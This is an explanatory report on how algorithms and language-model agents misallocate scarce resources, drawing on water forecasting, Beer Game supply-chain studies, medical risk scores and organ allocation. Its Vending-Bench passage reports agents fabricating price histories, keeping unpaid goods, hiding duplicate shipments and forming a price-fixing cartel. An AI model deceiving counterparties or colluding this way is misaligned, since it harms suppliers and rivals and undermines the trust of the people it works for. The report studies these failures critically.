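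The full loss was probably larger. Karla Nemeth, the department's director, says in Maven's Notebook's *In 2021, people used all the runoff in the Delta watershed* (2023) that officials understood the size of the problem only later. By then, the state had allocated a lot of water to farmers. Water that farmers use in spring isn't available in August, so an overestimate can leave too little water for later months even if every farm gets its fair share.

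Critics have blamed the forecast for much bigger losses, with less evidence. *Audit Request of the Department of Water Resources* (Gray, 2022), a state legislator's letter, put the excess releases at about 700,000 acre-feet. The auditor found that the department had released more than certain standards required in some months and couldn't produce enough records to explain why. AgNet West's *State Auditor Points Out Inadequacies with California Water Management* describes a release of 153,000 acre-feet from Lake Oroville, about twice what an agreement to protect wildlife required. Missing records don't show that the forecast caused these releases. The department disputed the audit and said its records were sufficient.

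Most of the hardship in 2021 came from the water shortage. Many farms that relied on federal water projects received no water from them, and clusters of household wells ran dry in two areas where this happened. A perfect forecast would have helped the state save some water for the summer, but it couldn't have increased the snowmelt reaching the rivers. The department's report on the year does not link any deaths to the forecast.

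### What California has changed

The department shortened the record used in its equation from 50 years to the most recent 30, which better reflect the current climate. It also began moving to models that simulate how snow builds up, melts and soaks into the ground. In September 2021 it hired the University of California San Diego to develop an experimental system that combines machine learning with such a simulation.

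*DWR Continues to Improve Forecasting as Spring Heats up in California* (Nemeth, 2026) lists further changes. The forecasts now include weather outlooks for the next six to ten days. In important watersheds, a new model tracks whether the snow is warm enough to melt, and aircraft measure the snow when there is money for flights. Staff can also see estimates of soil moisture and compare their forecasts with those of federal, private and academic groups. Being able to compare forecasts may be the most useful change, because in 2021 the state's staff had to email another agency to find out what they had missed.

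People still make some of the choices. According to a forecast note from the California Department of Water Resources (2026), staff choose between two sources of weather forecasts using "professional judgement" and the available data. Spring 2026 was a hard test of the new methods because the snowpack was about half the average and melted early. The department lowered its forecasts for every basin in March.

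### How much time there is to correct a mistake

Cities have years to correct mistakes in pipe replacement. A family that crews miss in 2018 can still get a new pipe in 2019, although nothing removes the lead they drank in the meantime. In Flint, fast feedback was not enough without someone who had both the authority and the will to change the plan. Crews learned the result of each dig immediately, but the city took about a year to act on the results.

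California's staff had weeks to act. They learned about the dry soil in March, but the forecast did not fall sharply until May. Each week of delay mattered more than in Flint because water released from a dam cannot be returned to the reservoir.

A dosing error at a drinking-water plant could leave staff only hours to act before it reaches customers. Suppose a plant sends 1,000 cubic metres an hour through a tank that holds 6,000. If the water moves through in order, a wrong dose takes six hours to reach the first customers. If the tank mixes completely, wrongly dosed water starts leaving at once, and after $t$ hours the change in concentration is $1 - e^{-t/6}$ of the full error, or about 28% after two hours. A daily laboratory test would be too slow to protect those customers, but a continuous sensor at the outlet could warn staff almost immediately.

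### Limits on AI in control rooms

The December 2025 guidance is strictest about AI systems that act directly on equipment. It advises operators to limit how much these systems can do without a person involved, because a problem can escalate before staff notice. It also says that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants. These are recommendations and are separate from any legal duty of human oversight.

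The agencies also recommend thresholds at which a plant stops using the AI and returns to ordinary automation or manual control. A guardrail, a fixed limit on what the system may do, can help enforce this. If the safe range for a disinfectant is 1 to 3 milligrams per litre and the AI outputs 8, the controller can block that dose and alert an operator. The guardrail wouldn't catch a dose of 1 on a day when dirty river water needs 2.5, so the guidance also recommends checking the AI against other sensors, which in this case could measure the disinfectant left in the treated water.

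Suppose an AI monitor checks 1,000 readings a day and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of them, or about 30 a month. If it also detects one real fault a month, about 30 of every 31 alarms are false, and tired operators may start to ignore them. The guidance therefore tells operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults.

Manual control works only if staff still know how to use it. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that people who rely on AI may lose the skills to run a plant by hand, and recommend training them to check its output against other instruments and their own senses. They also recommend that operators plan how to bypass or replace the AI when it fails. In 1992, London's ambulance managers removed the paper records that staff would have needed to take over manually.

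## Language-model agents running a simulated supply chain

Language models can also work as agents, making a series of decisions that software carries out. In Sierra Leone's trial, officials reviewed the program's recommendations before any medicine moved, but an agent in charge of a warehouse could place the orders itself. Researchers have tested such agents in simulations, often using the beer game, a classroom exercise in which players manage a supply chain.

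### How the Beer Game works

The Beer Game is a management exercise from the 1960s. Four players each run one firm in a supply chain: a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Every week, the first three decide how many cases of beer to order from the next firm up the chain, and the factory decides how many to brew. An order takes a week to arrive and a delivery takes two. The players can't talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

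Each case in stock costs a firm 0.50 a week. Each case that it owes but can't yet deliver, called its backlog, costs 1.00 a week. The team tries to minimise its total cost:

$$C = \sum_{t}\sum_{k}\left(0.5\,I_{k,t} + 1.0\,B_{k,t}\right)$$

Here $I_{k,t}$ is the stock of firm $k$ in week $t$, and $B_{k,t}$ is its backlog.

In the standard version, customers buy 4 cases a week for four weeks and 8 a week after that. This usually causes much larger swings in orders further up the chain, which is known as the bullwhip effect. In a simplified example, every firm wants its stock, plus the beer it has on order and minus what it owes, to equal the latest weekly order it received. When demand doubles, the retailer orders 8 cases to replace what it sold and 4 more to double its reserve. The wholesaler sees an order for 12 cases a week later, treats it as the new normal and orders 20:

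| Cases | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 | Week 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers buy | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Retailer orders | 4 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Wholesaler orders | 4 | 4 | 20 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Distributor orders | 4 | 4 | 4 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Factory brews | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 68 | 0 | 0 |

The factory brews 68 cases in week 5, when customers want 8, and then brews nothing for the next five weeks. Real players often do worse because they forget the beer already on its way and order it again.

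Zambia's clinics had a similar problem when malaria drugs for the rainy season arrived after the season had ended. But each firm in the game has only one customer, so the game leaves out a large part of allocating medicine, which is choosing who goes without it.

### Agents against students

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced all four players with language-model agents. Each week, an agent read its firm's stock, backlog and latest orders, and replied with the number of cases to order. The human baseline came from more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played the same game in 12 groups.

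The researchers also tried two kinds of help. In one, a central program told every agent what customers had bought that week. The other was a spending cap, which stopped an agent from ordering more than its budget allowed. These are the average costs over 20 weeks:

| | No help | Told customer demand | Spending cap | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 728 | 678 | 708 | 652 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 | 1,559 | 1,235 | 1,063 |
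| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,765 | 1,608 | 1,596 |
| GPT-4o mini (older) | 7,093 | 4,383 | 4,351 | not given |
| Students | 3,207 | | | |

The best configuration's supply-chain costs were 80% lower than the average student team's. It used Qwen-3 4B according to the paper's text, but Qwen2.5 3B Instruct according to the results table. Both models are small, and the study did not include the largest models available in 2026. Microsoft's Phi-4 and one version of DeepSeek-R1 could not play reliably, breaking basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases.

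The agents look better against the student average than against the median student team. The average covers 11 games with costs from 696 to 8,785, and the median was only 1,735. Without help, GPT-5 mini's costs were a third lower than the students' average but higher than their median. Qwen, also without help, had lower costs than all but one of the student teams. The researchers left out a game that cost 208,920. Including it would have raised the students' average above 20,000.

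Students may seem a weak baseline for professional managers, but Long and colleagues cite earlier research in which the two groups had similar results.

Small changes in the instructions could matter as much as the kind of help the agents received. When the researchers replaced "minimize total costs" with a more specific description of the same costs, GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 44%. Their table shows costs rising by 22% for GPT-5 mini and 70% for Qwen, although they call the effect on advanced models negligible. A health agency could easily make a change like this without expecting it to affect anyone's medicine.

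### The same game with different results

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. To see how much this mattered, the researchers played a 25-week game 30 times with each model and kept everything else the same:

| | Average cost | Worst run | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
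| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |

GPT-5 mini's worst run cost more than twice its average. The students' costs varied even more, from 1,583 to 14,755 for a 25-week game, apart from one game of 79,879 that the researchers excluded. But different teams played those games, and an employer can find out which of its managers are good, whereas the same agent did well in one run and badly in the next.

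Long and colleagues call the growth of these differences the agent bullwhip. They keep customer demand unchanged and compare the orders that each firm places in the same week of different runs. The agent bullwhip occurs if these orders vary more at firms further up the chain, or in later weeks. The ordinary bullwhip effect is measured by comparing the orders of different firms within one game.

In Qwen's games, the retailer's orders hardly varied between runs, while the distributor's and factory's varied widely. These differences appeared even when customers bought exactly 4 cases every week, and they grew over time because an unusual order changes the stock and backlog that the agent sees later. In the simplified chain above, if the retailer orders 5 cases instead of 4 in one run, the wholesaler orders 6, the distributor 8, and the factory brews 12.

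The researchers also prove a lower bound for a simplified chain in which each order includes some random error. If the errors are independent and have the same variance $\sigma^2$ at every firm, the variance between runs at the $k$-th firm, counting from the retailer, satisfies

$$V_k \ge 2\sigma^2\left(1 + \Gamma + \dots + \Gamma^{k-1}\right), \qquad \Gamma = 1 + 2\theta\lambda + \frac{2\theta^2\lambda^2}{2-\lambda}$$

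Here $\theta$ is the number of weeks of demand a firm tries to cover, and $\lambda$ is the weight its forecast gives to the latest order. With $\theta = 3$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, $\Gamma$ is 2.6. The retailer's variance is then $2\sigma^2$ and the factory's is at least $56\sigma^2$, so the factory's orders typically stray more than five times as far from their average as the retailer's do. Real agents don't follow this formula, and the proof allows negative orders, but the result shows how small errors can grow large without any change in demand.

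### Why repeated votes did not help

A common way to make a language model more consistent is to ask it the same question many times and use the most frequent answer. The researchers did this for every order, with 10 answers and then with 100. The runs varied about as much as before.

The researchers conclude that the model has no stable rule for managing stock. It overreacts to backlogs or ignores beer that is on its way, and asking again produces the same poor reasoning. This is probably right but incomplete, because a model that made the same mistake every time would produce identical runs. Close votes could explain the variation between runs. If the model answers "8 cases" 51% of the time and "20 cases" 49% of the time, the majority of 100 answers will still be "20 cases" nearly 40% of the time. The supply chain then magnifies the difference. Voting would make the runs much more consistent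 if the model gave one answer 80% of the time.

### Spending caps and extra training

In the 25-week game, a spending cap or extra training made Qwen much more reliable:

| Qwen-3 4B | Average cost | Worst run | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| With a spending cap | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
| With extra training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

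An agent that runs out of stock may overreact and place a huge order. The cap blocks that order before it can disrupt the rest of the chain. It reduced Qwen's average cost by 22% in this longer game but by only 3% in the 20-week game, perhaps because instability has more time to grow in a longer game.

A cap like this would be harder to set for medicine, because it would block correct responses to an emergency as well as panic orders. The researchers limited each agent's spending to twice the total customer demand, which they knew in advance. Customers buy 184 cases over the 25 weeks, so the cap allowed 368. If an epidemic tripled demand to 552, the agent could not order the last 184.

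The extra training used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat decisions that led to good results. The method plays several games and compares their costs. For game $i$, the score is

$$A_i = \frac{\text{average cost} - \text{cost}_i}{\text{standard deviation of the costs}}$$

If four games cost 900, 1,000, 1,100 and 1,400, the scores are about 1.1, 0.5, 0 and −1.6. Training makes the orders in the two cheapest games more likely and those in the most expensive game less likely. The most successful version scored each order separately, using the firm's costs from the week of the order onward.

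Training helped the supply chain when all four firms shared one model that learned from everyone's games. When each firm trained its own model on its own costs, the chain did worse than with no extra training. Long and colleagues blame a lack of coordination and stress the value of information about total costs. But their best version also scored each firm on its own costs, so sharing a model may have mattered more than that information. A national health agency could train one model on records from all its warehouses, but separate companies might refuse to pool their data.

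The trained model was tested on demand similar to that in its training. Average demand in training ranged from 5 to 20 cases a week, and demand in the test rose from 4 to 8. Nothing in the game resembled an epidemic that multiplies demand by ten or a war that closes the road to the warehouse, so the results can't show whether the model would stay reliable in a crisis.

### Other versions of the game

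In Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, agents based on DeepSeek and GPT models also produced a clear bullwhip effect. Customer demand varied randomly between 0 and 8 cases, and each set-up ran 32 times. The agents' orders were much less erratic on average than those of people in earlier experiments:

| Variance of orders, without shared information | Average | Median |
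|---|---|---|
| Four groups of agents | 29 to 58 | 12 to 23 |
| Two groups of people | 1,148 and 8,434 | 20 and 31 |

The medians are fairly close, so most of the difference in the averages comes from a few people who placed extreme orders. The Georgia Tech students' costs show the same pattern. In both studies, much of the agents' advantage comes from avoiding results as bad as the worst human ones.

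In tests by Jiang and colleagues, a fixed formula that adjusted orders to recent demand showed no statistically significant bullwhip effect. The formula also produces the same order whenever its inputs are the same. An agency choosing how to automate its orders should compare an agent with a formula like this as well as with its staff.

Findings differ on which information firms should share. In Jiang and colleagues' study, all four groups of agents placed steadier orders when they could see the other firms' stock and backlogs. Long and colleagues found that data on stock and deliveries helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse, while data on current customer demand helped every model. The two studies used different models and patterns of demand, so an agency would need to test its own system.

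Telling agents to be careful can also make a supply chain less stable. *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) compared agents that put safety first, agents that balanced the cost of holding stock against the cost of running out, and agents that kept little stock. The safety-first agents ordered extra to avoid running out and produced the largest swings, especially at the factory. A health ministry would naturally tell an agent never to run out of insulin. If the agents at every clinic and warehouse follow that instruction separately, the warehouses add their own reserves to clinic orders that already include one.

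Language models can't easily replace real people as the baseline. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, had older models without special reasoning modes repeat nine published experiments on management decisions, including the Beer Game. The models usually reproduced the main finding but often not the spread of human answers, including the extremes. An agency that tested its agent against simulated staff could therefore misjudge how often real staff make disastrous decisions.

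Newer tests could fill some of the gaps. *AIM-Bench* (2025) measures how often an agent runs out of stock as well as its costs, and stockouts are closer to what matters for medicine. In *EnterpriseBench* (2026), the other firms in the chain follow fixed equations, so it is easier to tell whether the agent caused a problem.

### Agents that manage a shop

Beer Game agents make one decision a week. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent also has to find suppliers, negotiate and deal with late deliveries. It receives $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, which takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. Some suppliers try to cheat it and others go out of business. The agent's score is the money in its bank account at the end of the year.

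| Model | Developer | Average final balance, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,200 |

Older models did worse. GPT-5.1 trusted suppliers too easily and once paid one that had gone out of business, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. But the newer Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, so an agency that automatically installed each new version could make its supply chain worse.

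According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the best result is about a quarter of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn. Because the $63,000 is an estimate, the comparison with people is much weaker than in the Beer Game.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three agents deceived suppliers. Opus made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. These methods are more worrying for medicine than how much money the agents made, because a hidden duplicate shipment of medicine could be stock that another clinic was waiting for.

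Futurism reports that in a version where several agents compete, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing cartel and sold chocolate at a large markup to rivals that were badly short of stock. The instructions for the single-player test tell agents that only their bank balance counts. This shows how an agent can behave when its objective leaves out everyone else's needs, though an agent with a better objective might behave differently.

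Agents have found real shops harder to run than the simulation. At a kiosk in the Wall Street Journal's offices, an agent with $1,000 bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and the business ended in financial ruin. The newspaper's reporters had manipulated the agent into giving away its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). People who needed a scarce medicine would have a much stronger reason to manipulate an agent that allocated it.

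Andon Labs has also given an agent called Luna $100,000 and a shop in San Francisco with two human employees (Observer, *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, 2026). By September 2026 the shop was losing money, according to a Slashdot headline.

### Agents with scarce medicine and food

Two simulations from 2025 come closer to life-and-death allocation. *Resilient Multi-Agent Negotiation for Medical Supply Chains* simulates a pandemic in which agents negotiate over medical supplies. Demand follows a standard epidemic model, which tracks how many people can still catch the disease, are infected or have recovered. Random disruptions interrupt supply, and hospital agents adjust their requests according to how badly a shortage would harm patients.

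This adds two features missing from the Beer Game, a surge in need and competition between recipients. It also gives recipients a reason to exaggerate their need. Suppose two hospitals each need 80 doses and only 100 exist. If the supplier divides them in proportion to requests and both hospitals are honest, each gets 50. If one asks for 160 instead, it gets 67 and the other gets 33. Inflated orders during rationing are a well-known cause of the bullwhip effect among human managers. Agents that deceive suppliers to earn more from a vending machine might also deceive them to get more doses for a hospital, so the supplier would need a way to check how many patients each hospital has.

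*Survival Games* (2025) simulates starvation directly. Three agents, two playing humans and one playing a robot, start with equal amounts of food that they can't replace. They eat every day, lose health when they don't have enough, and drop out of the game when their health reaches zero. Each can give food to the others or take it from them. The experiment tests whether an agent will harm others to save itself. It doesn't test whether an agent can divide food fairly and accurately among thousands of strangers, which an agent could fail to do without taking anything for itself.

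### Why a good average can hide a fatal run

In the Beer Game, a customer who can't get beer waits and collects it later. A late delivery of insulin may be useless, because a person with type 1 diabetes can die within days or weeks without it. The game's cost formula doesn't reflect this difference.

Suppose 100 patients each need one vial of insulin a week. A cautious agent keeps 400 vials in reserve and never runs out. This reserve costs 200 a week at the game's prices, or 5,000 over 25 weeks. A second agent keeps only 100 vials, which costs 50 a week. In 29 of its 30 runs nothing goes wrong, but in the other the clinic has no insulin for three weeks.

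| | Cautious agent | Agent with a small reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a normal run | 5,000 | 1,250 |
| Cost of the worst run | 5,000 | 1,700 |
| Average cost | 5,000 | 1,265 |
| Share of needs met across all runs | 100% | 99.6% |
| Patients without insulin for three weeks in the worst run | 0 | 100 |

The agent with the small reserve has the lower average cost and the lower worst cost, and it supplied 99.6% of the 75,000 vials that patients needed across the 30 runs. These measures don't show that the 300 missing vials were all meant for the same 100 people, who each missed three in a row. If 300 different patients had each missed one vial, many could probably have borrowed or stretched their supply for a week.

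Raising the penalty for a shortage would help. If the formula applied the penalty once for every missing vial, it would have to be about 375 instead of 1 before the cautious agent scored better. But an agency would also need to know how often disastrous runs happen, and 30 runs may be too few to find out. If an agent has a disastrous run once in every 100, there is a 74% chance that a test of 30 runs won't include one. An agency that then used the agent in 200 districts should expect about two such runs every 25 weeks, and possibly many more at once if the districts share a cause of failure.

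## Whether people catch and correct allocation errors

To correct an algorithm's bad allocation, staff have to notice it, have the authority to change it and make a better choice. If, for example, they notice 30% of errors, can act on 80% of those and choose well in 80% of the cases where they can act, they correct 19% of errors (0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8). Giving them complete authority would raise this to 24%, while noticing twice as many errors would raise it to 38%.

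### A risk score that doctors barely corrected

American health systems use risk scores to choose patients for care-management programmes, which offer people with complex illnesses extra appointments and help from dedicated nurses. The programmes are expensive, so places are scarce. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used score at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. They cite industry estimates that such tools cover about 200 million Americans a year.

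The score came from a statistical model that used one year's insurance claims to predict how much each patient's care would cost the next year. The model didn't use race. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% for the programme. For other patients above the 55th percentile, it gave their doctors extra information and asked them to consider enrolment.

The model predicted costs well. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, for example $5,147 and $4,995 at the median score. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of illnesses, so the model ranked them as if they were healthier. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including difficulty getting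 to appointments, less trust in the health system and discrimination.

To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the automatic cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. The proportion of Black patients above the cutoff rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is a best case, because the simulation used illnesses recorded during the year that the model was trying to predict. The researchers also trained three new models, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the patients that each model put in the top 3%:

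| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illness | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Doctors had a chance to correct the original score, because they knew their patients and took part in deciding who joined. About 1.3% of the sample enrolled. The researchers compared these patients with those whom other methods would have chosen:

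| How patients were chosen | Black patients | Share of all active chronic illness |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Worst predicted health overall | 29.2% | 7.6% |

Actual enrolment closed only about a tenth of the gap between random choice and choice by predicted health (0.9 of 8.6 percentage points), and the difference from random choice was not statistically significant. Enrolled patients also had no more chronic illness than randomly chosen patients would have had. Doctors weren't fully responsible for this, since the programme had its own eligibility rules, such as excluding nursing-home residents. Doctors may also have chosen the patients who seemed most likely to benefit, even if others were sicker.

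The study did not measure deaths. Obermeyer and colleagues estimate from earlier research that the gap in blood pressure between Black and white patients with the same score corresponds to a 7.6% difference in mortality, and the gap in blood sugar to a 30% difference. These figures indicate how much sicker the Black patients were. To estimate how many died because of the score, one would also need to know how much the programme reduces a patient's risk of death.

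### Why the bias was hard to notice

People sometimes fail to correct a computer because of automation bias, the tendency to accept its output without checking it enough. This bias may be one reason officials in Telangana trusted their database and managers in Sierra Leone changed so few recommendations.

A careful doctor could have missed the bias in the risk score, because no single patient's score was obviously wrong. Suppose she has ten Black and ten white patients near the cutoff, and the number of illnesses per patient has a standard deviation of 2.5 within each group. Even if Black patients at that score generally have one more illness on average, there is nearly a one-in-five chance that her white patients will average more illnesses than her Black patients. The researchers found the bias by comparing tens of thousands of patients.

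This kind of error calls for an audit, a check of results across many people. An audit can be fairly small. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a study of a method called AEquity, reports that the method could identify the problem with using spending as the target in a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. But the auditor has to think to compare the score with illness, because an audit that compared predicted costs with actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

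### What has happened to such scores since

The score's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tested a new target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues said they hoped to include the improvements in a future version.

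In a 2019 letter quoted in Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*, New York's regulators told UnitedHealth to show that its product, Impact Pro, was not discriminatory or stop using it. UnitedHealth replied that Impact Pro's score was highly predictive of cost and was only one of many pieces of information, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. That defence is reasonable if doctors use the other information to correct the score, but enrolment at the hospital suggests that they corrected it very little.

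It is unclear how well current risk scores perform. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the same example to examine how the choice of inputs affects this kind of bias, so designers may need to reconsider the inputs as well as the target. In *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*, an insurer says it uses algorithms in "almost every aspect of our business", including care management. Neither source measures how many sick patients today's scores miss.

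People making the same choices without a score might do worse. In another report in the AI Incident Database, a researcher named Ghani says his team compared algorithms with human decisions in public health, criminal justice and education, and found that the algorithms were biased, but less so than the people. His team had not published these comparisons, so they are weak evidence.

### UnitedHealth's predictions of nursing care

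Staff who notice an error may not be free to correct it. This is the central allegation about nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need nursing or rehabilitation care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth acquired the tool when it bought naviHealth in 2020. The dispute concerns Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide government-funded health benefits to older Americans.

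The news outlet STAT reported that internal documents set a goal for clinical staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the tool predicted, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours, so a goal applied to each patient would leave staff almost no room to disagree with the tool. Even if the goal applied to the total for a caseload of 50 such patients, it would allow only ten extra days, and a case manager who found two patients who each needed another week would exceed it unless she sent others home earlier than predicted.

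UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides who gets coverage. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth business that includes naviHealth, said staff use it as a guide to the care a patient may need and that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. The spokesperson also said the lawsuit "has no merit", according to the Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. An officially advisory tool can still determine most decisions if managers judge staff by how closely they follow it. Whether that happened at UnitedHealth is still in dispute.

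The families of two dead members filed the lawsuit in 2023. They allege that the company wrongly cut off payment for care, and that some patients deteriorated or died as a result. They also say that patients won more than 90% of appeals against denials, but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Even if both figures are right, they don't give the tool's error rate, because the many patients who didn't appeal may have had weaker cases or been too ill to fight. Appeals can also succeed too late, since a patient who wins after leaving a nursing home may get money back but can't recover the weeks of missed care.

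No court has found that the tool caused a death. The plaintiffs listed in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) include the estates of three patients. A fourth plaintiff, William Hull, has also died. In July 2026, *Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties* (2026) asked the court to replace him with his executors but gave no cause of death. Older people who have just left hospital often die even with good care, so the plaintiffs' deaths can't show whether the denials caused them.

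The case may end without an answer to that question. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims and let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, according to Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. Both depend on whether the company kept its promises about how it would make coverage decisions.

The plaintiffs are only now receiving the records that could settle the question of permission. In March 2026 the judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it had designed the tool to override doctors' judgement, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) later set a new deadline of September for the plaintiffs' expert evidence on whether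 to treat the case as a class action. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) shows that in August the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence more than a year after the deadline for doing so.

### Organs offered out of order

People who have full freedom to depart from an algorithm don't always use that freedom well. For each donated organ in the United States, a computer produces a ranked list of suitable patients, called a match run. The ranking follows official rules on medical urgency, distance and other factors, and does not rely on AI. In allocation out of sequence, staff skip patients on the list and give the organ to somebody else. This generally breaks the rules and deprives the skipped patients of their chance at that organ, according to *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* by HRSA, the federal agency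 that oversees the transplant network.

Out-of-sequence organ allocation used to be rare. Hooper Lundy's *New Study Finds Disparities in Out-of-sequence Distribution of Donated Kidneys* (2025), a law firm's summary of a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, reports 342 out-of-sequence kidney transplants in 2020, or 2% of kidney transplants from deceased donors, and 2,927 in 2023, or 16%. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* puts the rate for all organs at 19% in 2024. A New York Times investigation, reprinted by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025), describes a kidney that went to a man 3,557 places below the patient who should have had the first offer.

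The usual justification is speed, because a kidney deteriorates outside the body and staff may have to contact many hospitals before one accepts it. If going straight to a willing hospital saves a kidney that staff would otherwise have thrown away, one more person gets a transplant.

An example with invented numbers shows how often this would have to happen. Suppose 100 kidneys go to patients with a 4% chance of dying in the next year without one, instead of patients at the top of the list, whose risk is 7%. Assume for simplicity that everyone who gets a kidney survives the year and nobody else gets another offer. Skipping the list leads to seven deaths. If staff follow the list and use every kidney, four people die. If following the list means that some kidneys go to waste, each wasted kidney adds 0.07 deaths:

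deaths when following the list = 4 + 0.07 × kidneys wasted

Skipping therefore saves lives only if at least 43 of the 100 kidneys would otherwise have gone to waste. If the two groups were equally likely to die, saving even one kidney would be enough.

National figures don't show the drop in discarded kidneys that supporters of skipping patients on the waiting list hope for. The proportion discarded rose by 6.8% between 2020 and 2023, while skipping became much more common. It might have risen even more without skipping, perhaps because hospitals were recovering kidneys in worse condition. But the *JAMA Internal Medicine* study found large socioeconomic differences in who benefited, and concluded that skipping may have undermined efforts to use more organs.

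The New York Times found that the recipients were often less sick than the skipped patients and had not waited as long. Some recipients were not on the list. Becker's Hospital Review says the newspaper partly attributed the increase to favouritism and convenience.

In an interview with HCPLive (2026), Yu, who co-wrote a study of out-of-sequence kidney allocation, said that hospitals whose patients were skipped may never learn about it. Yu's study found no significant difference between kidneys allocated in and out of sequence, either in recipients' survival or in how long the kidneys lasted. That comparison doesn't show what happened to the patients who were skipped. Some will have received another offer soon afterwards, and others may have died waiting.

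Manual changes can also make errors harder to notice later. In an "open offer", a hospital accepts an organ for one patient and then gives it to a backup patient. Staff at the organ procurement organisation, which arranges donations, typically change the first patient's "yes" to a "no" in the computer, according to an HRSA (2025) letter. Anyone who later checks the records would think the first patient had declined. The preprint *Nonstandard coding of deceased-donor kidney out-of-sequence allocation* also found that the way staff code their decisions hides some cases in which patients were skipped.

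Another letter from HRSA (2025) describes more than 700 active registrations, at 16 transplant centres, that accepted only donors aged 98 or 99. These patients were on the list but had almost no chance of an offer. Officials had told centres in April 2020 that they could stop offers to some patients because of COVID-19, and five of the nine centres in an earlier investigation cited that message. A sensible emergency measure seems to have stayed in place for years because nobody reversed it.

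Oversight has increased since then. The government launched a public dashboard in August 2025, and HRSA's *A Year in Review* lists standard definitions and new tools for checking compliance. *Organ transplant system sees reforms and new safeguards* reports that the rate has fallen. The network's board was still discussing next steps in April 2026 (OPTN 2026 meeting summary).

Staff can still have good reason to depart from the list. In the UK, doctors who departed from the liver ranking gave cancer patients more livers than the faulty score would have. The American practice is harder to defend because staff seldom had to show how an exception would save an organ or help a sicker patient.

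### Whether skills fade

Staff may also lose the ability to make good decisions if a computer makes most of them, which is called deskilling. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for growths that could become cancer. AI can highlight possible growths on the screen while the doctor works.

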